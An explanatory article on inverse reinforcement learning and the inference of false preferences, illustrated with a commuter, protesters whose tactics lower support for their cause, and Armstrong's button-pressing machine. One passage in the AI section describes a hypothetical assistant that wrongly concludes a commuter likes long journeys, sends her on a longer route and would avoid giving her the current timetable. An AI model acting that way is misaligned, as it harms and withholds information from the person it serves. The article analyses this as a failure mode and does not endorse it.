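# Inferring what people want when their actions work against their stated goals

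## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent (a person, an animal or a program) wants from what it does. Economists have pursued the same aim for longer, and both fields start from the observation that people mostly do things that get them what they want. This works well enough for a driver choosing between streets, but less well for someone whose actions set back a *stated goal*, which is what a person or group says it is trying to achieve. For example, a protest can lower public support for its cause, and an observer who considers only behaviour may then conclude that the protesters wanted support to fall. The observer has then inferred a *false preference*, which is a preference that people do not have. Whether a method makes this error depends mostly on what it assumes about how people's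 preferences lead to their actions.

### A commuter and her reward function

Suppose a commuter can get to work by either of two train routes. A *state* is her situation at a given moment (which platform, what time), and an *action* is something she can do there, such as boarding a train or waiting for the next. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, since trains run late and connections fail. The *transition function* gives those probabilities, so it describes what her actions really cause. Her *reward function*, R, describes what she wants by giving a number to each state or action. If she cares only about time, R might be minus one for every minute of the journey. The *value* of an action, usually written Q, is the total reward she can expect from it now and later, with later rewards normally counting for a little less.

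Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in each situation, for instance that at five past seven she boards the direct train nine mornings in ten. Behaviour can reveal only the policy, however long anyone watches. The *planner* is the process, with all its biases and errors, that turns her reward function, or what she wants, into her policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an observer's account of this process a "behavioural model". In their railway example, one route is direct, and the other has several changes and is slightly faster if every connection works but slower if one fails. An optimal traveller might take the route with changes, while a traveller with limited powers of calculation might prefer the direct route because less can go wrong, even if both want the same thing.

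Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from an environment and a record of optimal behaviour in it. They hoped this would help machines learn skills from experts and show what natural systems such as animals are optimising. Learning from experts is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. To use an example from Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody knows how to write down a reward function for scrambling an egg, but plenty of people can demonstrate it.

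Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large and always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. To choose among them, they preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find that function efficiently, but the observed behaviour fits the others equally well.

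Economists call inferring preferences from people's choices, instead of asking about them, *revealed preference*. The branch closest to IRL is dynamic discrete choice, which dates from the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same equations. The fields differ more in how they use the preferences they infer. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. In a 2024 engineering application, a team working with Google Maps data inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The team used these preferences to recommend routes,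 improving route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Boltzmann rationality

Real people do not choose optimally every time, and a strict assumption of optimality breaks down at the first slip. Most IRL methods therefore allow for noise. The commonest allowance is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an agent in state s picks action a with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

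The sum runs over all the actions open to the agent, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better ones. Suppose the commuter's fast route is worth 2 to her and the slow route 1. At β = 1 the odds are e² to e¹, so she takes the fast route 73% of the time and the slow one 27%. At β = 3 the split is 95% to 5%. At β = 0 she takes each route half the time, and as β grows without limit, her chance of taking the fast route approaches 100%. Worse mistakes are also rarer. If the slow route were worth −1 instead of 1, she would take it only 5% of the time even at β = 1.

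*LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to an axiom about choice by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it is the same as the economists' multinomial logit model and, when there are only two options, the Bradley-Terry model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it by assuming only that people settle for good enough, with choices that fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. A smaller shortfall gives a higher β.

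The two fields interpret the 27% differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. In the economists' version, the commuter never errs. Some mornings the slow route is better for her because she has a heavy suitcase or it is raining, and her choice looks random only because the observer doesn't know these reasons. An early Bayesian form of IRL treats the same 27% as failed optimisation. Both interpretations can produce the same numbers, so a good fit to the data does not show whether an odd choice was a mistake or a preference.

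The formula also has a known technical flaw. If a second slow train, identical to the first, is added, the slow trains' combined share at β = 1 rises from 27% to 42%, though nothing the commuter cares about has changed. A more serious limitation for people who act against their own goals is that, under any positive β, the best option is also the most frequent choice. The observer therefore has to treat an error that someone makes most of the time as a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that noisy rationality does not cover all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the formula captures an inability to optimise but not an agent who gets better with practice, such as a commuter in her first week in a new city.

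### Bayes' rule for a reward function

With a noisy planner in hand, an observer can treat candidate reward functions as hypotheses and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\; P(R).$$

P(R) is how plausible the observer found the reward function beforehand. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that reward function would behave as observed. It also depends on how the person plans and what she thinks her actions will cause, so the observer has to specify both. The full likelihood is P(behaviour | R, p, b), where p is the planner and b is her beliefs about her actions' effects, which may be wrong. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes the same point about planners, stating that an IRL problem is incomplete until someone specifies how behaviour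 depends on reward.

The commuter example shows how strongly the inference depends on b. Suppose the observer starts with two equally plausible hypotheses. Either she wants to arrive early (fast route worth 2, slow route 1) or she wants a long ride to read in (fast route worth 1, slow route 2). She plans with β = 1 and takes the slow train three mornings in a row. If she knows the train times, each morning favours the long-ride hypothesis by 73 to 27, and after three mornings the observer is 95% sure that she likes long rides. If she instead relies on an old timetable in which the two journey times are swapped, she thinks the slow train is the fast one, and the same calculation should make the observer 95% sure that she wants to arrive early.

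An observer who thinks it equally likely that she has the old timetable or the new one ends up exactly where he began, at 50%. More mornings of the same kind do not help him. (A real commuter would presumably notice the office clock, and a change in her behaviour after that would be informative.)

In practice, most methods assume what the agent believes and infer the reward from its behaviour. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and warn that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods that don't explicitly model the environment still make it implicitly. Researchers can instead infer beliefs when the reward is not in doubt. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong did this in 2025 with professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. They found that the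 players did not serve optimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. If they had assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward, the same serves would have looked like a preference for certain directions.

### Ambiguities that matter and ambiguities that do not

Even when the planner and the beliefs are fixed, behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) observes that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward. For example, routes worth 6 and 3 at β = 1 yield the same choices as routes worth 2 and 1 at β = 3. This part of the ambiguity is harmless, because tripling every reward changes the units but leaves the commuter wanting the same things in the same order.

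A second ambiguity is harmless only while the world stays as it is. Pick any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the true reward r by

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s),$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards and s′ runs over the states that may come next. The new reward function pays out early for good things to come and takes the payment back later, and it leads to exactly the same policy. In the commuter's case, it can shift the reward from reaching the office to boarding the 7.10. While the 7.10 goes to the office, nobody can tell the two apart. If the railway sends it to another town, the observer who credited her with a fondness for the 7.10 will predict that she boards it anyway. Skalse and Abate find the same pattern for all the standard planners: the leftover ambiguity does no damage in the environment where the learning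 took place, and carries no guarantee elsewhere.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the choice of units, from ambiguity that shrinks when the observer watches the same agent in a different environment. Ambiguity is worse when the planner is also unknown, because the observer then can't tell from behaviour alone whether the planner or the reward is odd.

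### Seven explanations for a gap between word and deed

Suppose the commuter says she wants to get to work as early as she can, but takes the slow train every day. An observer could explain this in at least seven ways, each of which changes a different part of the model.

| Explanation | In the commuter's case | What the observer must revise |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Her timetable is out of date and lists the slow train as the quicker one | Her beliefs about effects |
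| Poor planning | She knows every departure time but has never worked out that one change would save a quarter of an hour | The planner |
| Weakness of will | Each night she means to catch the fast train, which leaves earlier, and each morning she stays in bed | The planner or the reward function, depending on whom one asks |
| Second motive | She wants to be early, and she also wants a seat and time to read | The reward function, which needs another term |
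| Insincerity | She is telling her manager what he likes to hear | The weight given to her words |
| Outside constraint | Her season ticket is not valid on the fast train | The set of actions open to her |
| The observer's own error | The fast train has run late for months, and the observer is going by the printed times | The observer's transition function |

A person's actions can appear to conflict with her stated goal for several reasons at once. If the reasons are false belief, poor planning, outside constraint or the observer's own error, she still wants what she says she wants. A second motive makes her statement incomplete, and only insincerity makes it untrue. Weakness of will is harder to interpret. If a woman sets an alarm and then switches it off, her behaviour alone can't establish which action reflects her real preference, so someone has to decide by making a *normative assumption*.

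If an observer assumes that a person plans almost optimally, has accurate beliefs and can choose freely, and that his own knowledge of the train times can't be wrong, he has ruled out five of the seven explanations before looking at any data. The remaining two are that she has a second motive or that she was insincere about her goal, and both explain her behaviour by what she wants.

Researchers have worked on relaxing some of these assumptions more than others. Some infer the constraints on an agent from its behaviour, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that an observer who is wrong about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophically wrong about what the person wants. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight error in the observer's transition function can lead to very large errors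 in the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on distinguishing an inability to optimise from a false belief.

### Why this matters for AI

Developers already train AI systems on inferred preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the premise that people have a hidden reward function and that their choices follow it with Boltzmann noise, usually with one fixed β for all choices. If raters regularly mistake confident answers for correct ones, a reward model fitted on that premise will score confident answers higher, as if raters wanted confidence itself.

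How much harm a false preference does depends on how it is used. Skalse and Abate point out that a system that only imitates people can work with the wrong reward function, as long as it imitates them well. A robot that copied the commuter would board the slow train and arrive no later than she does. A system that tries to serve her will look for better ways to satisfy whatever preference it has inferred. Suppose the slow train takes fifteen minutes longer than the fast one, and an assistant concludes that she enjoys long journeys. It may find her a route that takes an hour longer than the slow train. Her *regret*, the value she loses by her own true reward function when someone acts on a different one, is now five times what she lost through her own mistake. The assistant would also rate giving her the current timetable as a bad move, because she would then start taking the fast train.

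## A protester whose campaign lowers support for the cause

Protesters who block a road may harm their cause, and critics of disruptive protest say that they regularly do. This would be *counterproductive advocacy*, which is action that makes its stated goal less likely to be reached. Researchers disagree about how often it happens, partly because they measure different things.

### The activist's dilemma

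The best-known evidence comes from six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020). *The activist's dilemma*, which reports them, defines a protest action as extreme if people perceive it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, and gave them stories about protests. Participants then rated their support for the movement and their willingness to join it at a future event. The total sample was 3,399, according to Dolan (2020) in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The movements included animal rights, Black Lives Matter and the anti-abortion movement, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property.

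In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Sympathy for the cause did little to prevent the loss of support. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals of anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam to keep his supporters from a campaign event. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme anti-Trump protests even made people more willing to support Trump. The researchers think people judge such actions immoral, feel less connected to the protesters, stop identifying with them and then withdraw their support.

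Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) estimated the size of the effect in a later pair of experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They described an animal rights group to participants in several versions. In the peaceful version, its members held marches and teach-ins. In the radical version, they blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Average support was 3.94 for the peaceful version and 2.99 for the radical one, a drop of about half a standard deviation. A radical demand lowered support about twice as much as radical tactics did. Support was 4.46 when the group wanted to improve factory farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food.

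The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four climate protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The extreme protests lowered support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme protests.

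Feinberg and his colleagues call this a dilemma because extreme protest also brings publicity and puts pressure on institutions. But activists may not know they face it. In an exploratory pilot study, the researchers surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take part in extreme actions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, these activists believed that such actions would raise popular support. An earlier draft of the research, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, gives this belief as the reason for their willingness. The sample is small, and its members had applied to take part, so it can't show how common the belief is among activists. It does show that some people who choose a counterproductive tactic want the goal they state but misjudge the tactic's effect.

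### Support for whom, and for what

"Support" can mean several things, and a protest may raise one while lowering another. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) separate effects on the movement from effects on its demand, and effects on public opinion from effects on government policy. They apply these distinctions to Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic, sporting events and museums from 2022 to 2025 to stop new oil and gas licences.

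Just Stop Oil was very unpopular, with only 16% of the public viewing it favourably, and the Conservative government cited its actions to justify tougher laws against protest. But concern about climate change hardly changed, and the Labour government that followed went ahead with a ban on new North Sea licences. When the group announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025, it claimed to have won. Berglund and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the group did not turn the public or policymakers against climate policy, and that nobody can say whether the parties would have acted differently without it.

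Experiments that measure several outcomes also find mixed effects. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes work by Clara Vandeweerdt, who had people read a news article about either a Danish motorway blockade or the interruption of a televised snooker match in the UK. Compared with people who read nothing, they were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, but their general concern about it stayed the same. Their support for the activists' specific demand fell. For example, people who read about the blockade, which was against new motorways, became more favourable to building them. Vandeweerdt stresses that the gain in attention was much larger than the backlash.

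Other recent work finds that the backlash is mainly against the activists. According to *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, British people who read articles about such activism became more supportive of environmental policy but less inclined to call themselves environmentalists. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports research by Jarren Nylund and others in which extreme protests made people dislike the groups behind them but may have increased concern about climate change.

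A disruptive group may also increase support for its more moderate allies by making them look reasonable in comparison. Sociologists call this a positive *radical flank effect*. (In a negative one, the radicals reduce support for the moderates.) Simpson and colleagues tested this by also asking participants about a moderate group, described identically to everyone. Support for this group was higher among people who had just read about radical tactics, at 5.25 against 5.01 for animal rights and 73.2 against 69.3, on a different scale, for climate. Both gains are about a seventh of a standard deviation, much smaller than the drop in support for the radicals. The radical tactics did not lower support for climate policies or for broader animal rights aims. The researchers acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession makes such a contrast more likely, and the French experiment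 found no gain for moderates.

Outside the laboratory, the effect seems to be brief and to depend on politics. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments to test whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles and commenters at left-leaning outlets were more favourable to Fridays for Future, and commenters at right-leaning outlets were less so. These patterns did not hold over longer periods.

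Mayrhofer and colleagues also suggest why experiments tend to find harm and field studies often do not. People in an experiment are usually encountering the group for the first time, so the researchers record a first reaction, which may be mostly annoyance. In real life, people hear about the same activists for months and may get used to them. This is plausible, but nobody has yet followed the same people for long enough to confirm it. There is strong evidence that disruptive groups make themselves unpopular, weaker evidence that they reduce support for their demands, and very little evidence that any such reduction lasts.

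### What an observer would infer

Suppose a protester says she wants a ban on new oil wells. She can block a road, which lowers public support for the ban by 2 points, or lobby politicians, which raises it by 1. These numbers are invented, and the evidence above suggests that a real observer should be less sure of them. Each point of support is worth +1 to someone who wants the ban and −1 to someone who opposes it. She chooses with Boltzmann noise at β = 1. The observer starts out 95% sure that she wants the ban, and gives a 5% chance that she secretly opposes it and hopes to discredit the campaign.

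If her beliefs about effects are accurate, the chances that she blocks the road are

$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{wants}) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{1}} \approx 4.7\%, \qquad P(\text{block} \mid \text{opposes}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-1}} \approx 95.3\%.$$

A saboteur is therefore about 20 times (exactly e³) as likely as a sincere protester to block the road. The observer began with odds of 19 to 1 that the protester was sincere. One blockade divides those odds by 20, which leaves him 49% sure that she wants the ban. A second leaves him 4.5% sure, so he now believes with some confidence that she opposes the ban, even though she has spent two days sitting on a road to support it.

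Modeling her choices as noisier doesn't help much. At β = 0.5, each blockade divides the odds by about 4.5 instead of 20, so the observer makes the same error but needs twice as many blockades to do it. His estimate falls to 49% after two blockades and 4.5% after four.

Allowing for a mistaken belief has a much larger effect. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the signs of both effects reversed, so she expects a blockade to raise support by 2 points and lobbying to lower it by 1. He assumes this mistake is equally likely whether or not she wants the ban. He now has four hypotheses to weigh.

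| Hypothesis | Before any protest | Chance of a blockade | After one blockade | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ban, accurate beliefs | 66.5% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Wants the ban, reversed beliefs | 28.5% | 95.3% | 80.5% | 89.1% |
| Opposes the ban, accurate beliefs | 3.5% | 95.3% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| Opposes the ban, reversed beliefs | 1.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0% |

After one blockade he is 90% sure that she wants the ban, and after two he is 89% sure. The figure stays there even if she blocks a road every week for a year. Repeated blockades rule out the first and last hypotheses, but the middle two predict exactly the same behaviour. A woman who wants support to rise and thinks blockades raise it will act the same way as one who wants support to fall and knows that blockades lower it. This is a small instance of a general theorem about preferences that behaviour cannot tell apart.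 The 89% comes from the odds of 28.5 to 3.5 that the observer started with.

His final answer therefore depends heavily on how likely he thought the mistake was beforehand. If he gave reversed beliefs a 1% chance, he ends up 16% sure that she wants the ban. At 5% he ends up 50% sure, and at 10% he ends up 68% sure. If he thought reversed beliefs were as likely as accurate ones, he stays at 95%, for the same reason that the commuter's two timetables left her observer at 50%. If he thought reversed beliefs were more likely than accurate ones, blockades make him more confident that she is sincere, because most sincere protesters would then prefer blockades and most saboteurs would avoid them. If the activists in the pilot study are at all typical, reversed beliefs are common enough to put him in this range.

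### Telling the protester about the poll

To separate the two remaining hypotheses, the observer has to change something that matters to only one kind of protester. He could show the protester a poll which finds that blockades lower support for the ban. If she is sincere and believes the poll, she should change her tactics, whereas a saboteur already knows this and carries on.

Suppose first that she is certain to believe it. If her beliefs were reversed, they are now accurate, and her chance of choosing another blockade drops from 95.3% to 4.7%. The observer was 89% sure that she wants the ban. His confidence rises above 99% if she switches to lobbying and falls to 29% if she blocks another road.

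A real protester might well not believe the poll. She may think that her opponents paid for it or that people warm to a cause more slowly than pollsters can measure. The Stanford Graduate School of Business also notes that committed activists tend to assume that the public feels nearly as strongly as they do, and a poll that contradicts this will look wrong to them. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that she dismisses it. Her chance of another blockade, if she is sincere but mistaken, is then

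$$0.6 \times 95.3\% + 0.4 \times 4.7\% \approx 59\%.$$

A saboteur's chance is still 95.3%. The two figures are now fairly close, so a further blockade tells him little and he goes from 89% to 83%. If she keeps on blocking roads he stays at about 83%, since the sincere protesters who dismiss the poll behave just like saboteurs. If she switches, on the other hand, he still becomes about 99% sure that she is sincere, because a saboteur would rarely do so. (A clever saboteur might switch for a while to keep up appearances, which would weaken even this evidence.)

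People who show activists research that their campaign lowers support for the cause, and then see them carry on, may conclude too quickly that the activists never cared about the goal. That conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the activists believed the research, so observers would do better to check that first.

He could also look for a decision whose effect nobody disputes. Suppose she takes part in an open vote on the ban, and a vote in favour is worth +1 to a supporter and −1 to a saboteur, with the signs swapped for a vote against. At β = 1, a supporter votes in favour 88% of the time and a saboteur 12% of the time. If the observer sees her vote in favour, his probability that she is a supporter rises from 89% to 98%, and he doesn't need to know what she thinks about roads. Researchers can also estimate an agent's beliefs about effects from tasks where its goal is already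 known.

### When the observer has the effect wrong

Now suppose the observer is wrong about blockades. They raise support for the ban by 2 points, while lobbying raises it by 1, and the protester knows this. Blocking roads is then the better tactic for anyone who wants the ban. An observer with the right numbers would raise his probability that the protester wants the ban from 95% to 98% after one blockade and 99% after two. An observer who still thinks blockades lower support by 2 points would drop to 49% and then 4.5%, as before, and wrongly conclude that the protester probably doesn't want the ban.

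He could easily get the wrong number by, for example, asking people how protests affect them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* describes a survey in which 46% of respondents said that disruptive tactics lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said the tactics raised it. But when the researchers reminded people of such protests in an experiment, their beliefs about human-driven climate change did not change. The two results don't strictly conflict, because supporting action is different from believing in the problem. Even so, asking people how they reacted is a poor substitute for measuring whether their views changed.

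Another mistake is to read too much into a trend. In May 2023, more British people supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed it. By July, when Just Stop Oil was constantly in the news, more people opposed the ban than supported it. Berglund and colleagues doubt that this was the backlash it appears to be. The shift came mainly from Conservative voters, when the Conservative government was presenting new licences as a way to reduce dependence on imported energy, particularly from Russia. In a small survey that month, only 17 of 250 people could describe Just Stop Oil's demand reasonably accurately, and people can hardly turn against a demand because of a group if they don't know the group is making it. By February 2025, more people supported a ban than opposed it again.

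The observer may also be measuring the wrong outcome. Brookings' *How does activism affect the climate debate?* (2024) reports that activists judge an action by how much media attention it gets. By that standard Just Stop Oil did extremely well, because its small disruptions got more coverage than a march hundreds of times larger by Extinction Rebellion, another climate group. The activists can therefore count an action as a success when an observer looking at the next week's poll would call it a failure. They may be wrong that attention will eventually bring about the change they want, but that again would be a mistake about effects.

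Allowing for reversed beliefs gives the observer some protection here, partly by accident. If he gives a 30% chance that her beliefs about blockades are the reverse of his, he still ends up about 89% sure that she wants the ban, because he mistakes a protester who is right about blockades for one who is wrong. But suppose he shows her his poll, and she has good reason to think it misleading and blocks another road. If he assumed that any sincere protester would believe the poll, his confidence drops to 29%, and he counts his own error as evidence against her. To avoid this, he would have to include his own uncertainty about the effect of blockades in the calculation, as well as hers.

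### Protest as expression, or for standing in the group

Some protesters are not trying to change opinion. In a passage that Dolan quotes, Feinberg and his colleagues note that activists who are outraged, or who think change is nearly impossible, may use extreme protest "as a form of self-expression or even catharsis". *A fight against all odds?* (2025) linked repression to protest intentions through moral outrage, and found that high political efficacy, roughly a strong belief that political action can work, could weaken the sense of moral obligation. Someone who protests out of duty or outrage may therefore carry on when success looks unlikely. It is hard to say how many protesters are like this. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) calls the psychological predictors of law-breaking and violent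 climate action poorly understood.

To represent such a protester, the observer has to add a term to her reward function. Suppose she wants the ban and knows that a blockade lowers support for it by 2 points, but making a stand on the road is worth 6 to her in itself. The blockade is then worth 4 to her in total and lobbying is worth 1. The difference is again 3, so she blocks the road 95.3% of the time, like the mistaken protester and the saboteur. An observer who concludes that she would give up some support for the ban to make a stand has understood her correctly. He infers a false preference only if his model has no term for expression and he has to explain the blockades by opposition to the ban.

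The poll is much less useful once the observer allows for an expressive protester, because she would believe it and block the road anyway. Suppose his 89% confidence that the protester wants the ban is divided equally between the mistaken and expressive hypotheses. He shows her a poll that she is certain to believe, and she blocks another road. This lowered his confidence to 29% when he hadn't considered the expressive hypothesis. Now he is still 81% sure that she wants the ban, though he no longer thinks she is mistaken about blockades.

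She might also not care about the ban either way. If she values making a stand at 3 and the ban at 0, she also blocks the road 95.3% of the time. To tell her apart from the others, the observer could offer a march that is as satisfying as a blockade but raises support by 1 point. The table gives each protester's chance of choosing the blockade, first over lobbying and then over the march.

| Protester | Over lobbying, before the poll | Over lobbying, once she believes the poll | Over the march, once she believes the poll |
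|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ban, was mistaken about blockades | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Wants the ban and wants to make a stand | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Only wants to make a stand | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Opposes the ban | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The march is hard to arrange, since much of the satisfaction of a blockade may come from the disruption itself. But it would be the most useful thing anyone could offer the second protester, whose self-expression has been lowering support for a cause she believes in.

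A desire for status in the group has a similar effect, but it depends on who is watching. A protester may block roads because her friends admire people who get arrested, and may worry that they will think less of her if she spends the day writing to politicians. If their admiration is worth 6 to her, she makes the same choices as the woman who wants to make a stand. The observer can tell the two apart by what she does when her friends will never find out. Without their admiration, a blockade is worth −2 to her and lobbying +1, and she blocks the road only 5% of the time. The woman who wants to make a stand would still block it in front of strangers, and the saboteur might prefer to stay anonymous.

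## A button-pressing machine whose values cannot be read off

Stuart Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine that an observer can know everything about and still be unable to say what it wants. So a shortage of data may not fully explain the difficulty of the protester's observer, who saw a few blockades and knew little else about her.

Each turn, the machine presses one of two buttons, B(0) or B(1). An outsider controls a third button, X. The machine's program tells it only to start with B(0), switch to the other button whenever the outsider presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

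Armstrong suggests three reward functions the machine might have. Suppose it runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth turn.

| Reward function | What X does on this reading | Score in this run | How a helper should use X |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0): a point for each press of B(0) | It overrides the machine, like brain surgery on an unwilling patient | 6 out of 10 | Never press it |
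| R(1): a point for each press of B(1) | It frees the machine, as if from a tiresome social obligation | 4 out of 10 | Press it once, before the first turn |
| R(2): a point for B(0) after an even number of X presses, and for B(1) after an odd number | It changes which button the machine enjoys | 10 out of 10 | It makes no difference |

Every point under R(0) is a point missed under R(1), so a helper who confuses the two does the worst thing possible.

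In the discussion under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one reader asked why we can't just say that the machine, like a retractable pen, has no values. Another suggested that reward functions apply only to agents that predict the results of their actions and pick the best, which this machine doesn't do. Armstrong replied that many human values are like the machine, because they shift with influences that people aren't sure are relevant. He also thought that a more sophisticated agent would raise the same question. A chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops might want to keep them, or it might want to win but overrate bishops because of a programming error.

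### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned the example into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Their observer already knows the agent's environment and its complete policy, π, so he can learn nothing more by watching. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function fits the agent if p(R) = π.

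Armstrong's machine has two states, "even" and "odd", depending on whether the outsider has pressed X an even or odd number of times. It can press either of two buttons in each state, so there are four possible policies. The machine follows the one that presses B(0) in the even state and B(1) in the odd state. A planner is any rule that assigns one of the four policies to each reward function.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. This planner fits the machine whether it loves B(0), hates B(0) or hates pressing buttons of any kind. The converse is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads to that policy.

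The same problem appears in Bayes' rule, where an observer who doesn't know the planner has to add up over all of them:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

He can't do this until he decides how probable each planner is, and he can't learn that from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

Watching the same agent in a new environment resolves some ambiguities, but not necessarily this one. If the observer moves the machine to a room with ten buttons, a planner that ignores the reward function can ignore it there too.

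### Pairs that fit any agent

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that are called *degenerate* because they fit any agent and explain nothing about it. Two of them use a reward function called R_π, which is 1 for the actions the agent takes and 0 for all others. The table shows each pair checked against the machine.

| Planner | Reward function | Even state | Odd state |
|---|---|---|---|
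| Indifferent: always puts out π | 0 for everything | B(0), whatever the rewards | B(1), whatever the rewards |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | R_π | B(0) pays 1 and B(1) pays 0, so it presses B(0) | B(1) pays 1 and B(0) pays 0, so it presses B(1) |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | B(0) pays −1 and B(1) pays 0, so it presses B(0) | B(1) pays −1 and B(0) pays 0, so it presses B(1) |

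For this machine, R_π is the same as R(2), the reward under which it is always rational. The pairs imply very different things about how well the machine is doing. If it is indifferent, nothing that happens to it matters. If it is greedy, it has never made a mistake. If it is anti-greedy, it loses a point every turn, so switching it off would be kindest.

The anti-greedy pair comes from a more general trick. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel:

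$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

So for every pair that fits, there is another that fits equally well and has the opposite reward function. In one pair that fits, the machine wants B(0) presses and X reverses its judgement, so it picks the better button in the even state and the worse one in the odd state. If both halves of the pair change sign, the machine dislikes B(0), picks the worse button at first, and picks the better one after the outsider presses X. This pair also fits, and it is the R(1) reading from the first table.

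### What a wrong guess could cost

Now suppose someone has to act on an agent's behalf without knowing its reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that, whatever policy he follows, there is some reward function by which he does at least half as badly as anyone could. If Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π under R, then for every π

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

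The reason is again that R and −R are both possible. A policy that scores well under R scores badly under −R, and its regrets under the two always add up to the gap between the best and worst scores available, so at least one regret must be half that gap or more. For example, someone who presses a button for the machine can have a regret of at most 2 per turn, when his button gives a reward of −1 and the other gives +1. If he always presses B(0), his regret could be 2 every turn. If he tosses a coin, his average reward is 0 when the best choice would give 1, so his average regret is 1 per turn, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case regret.

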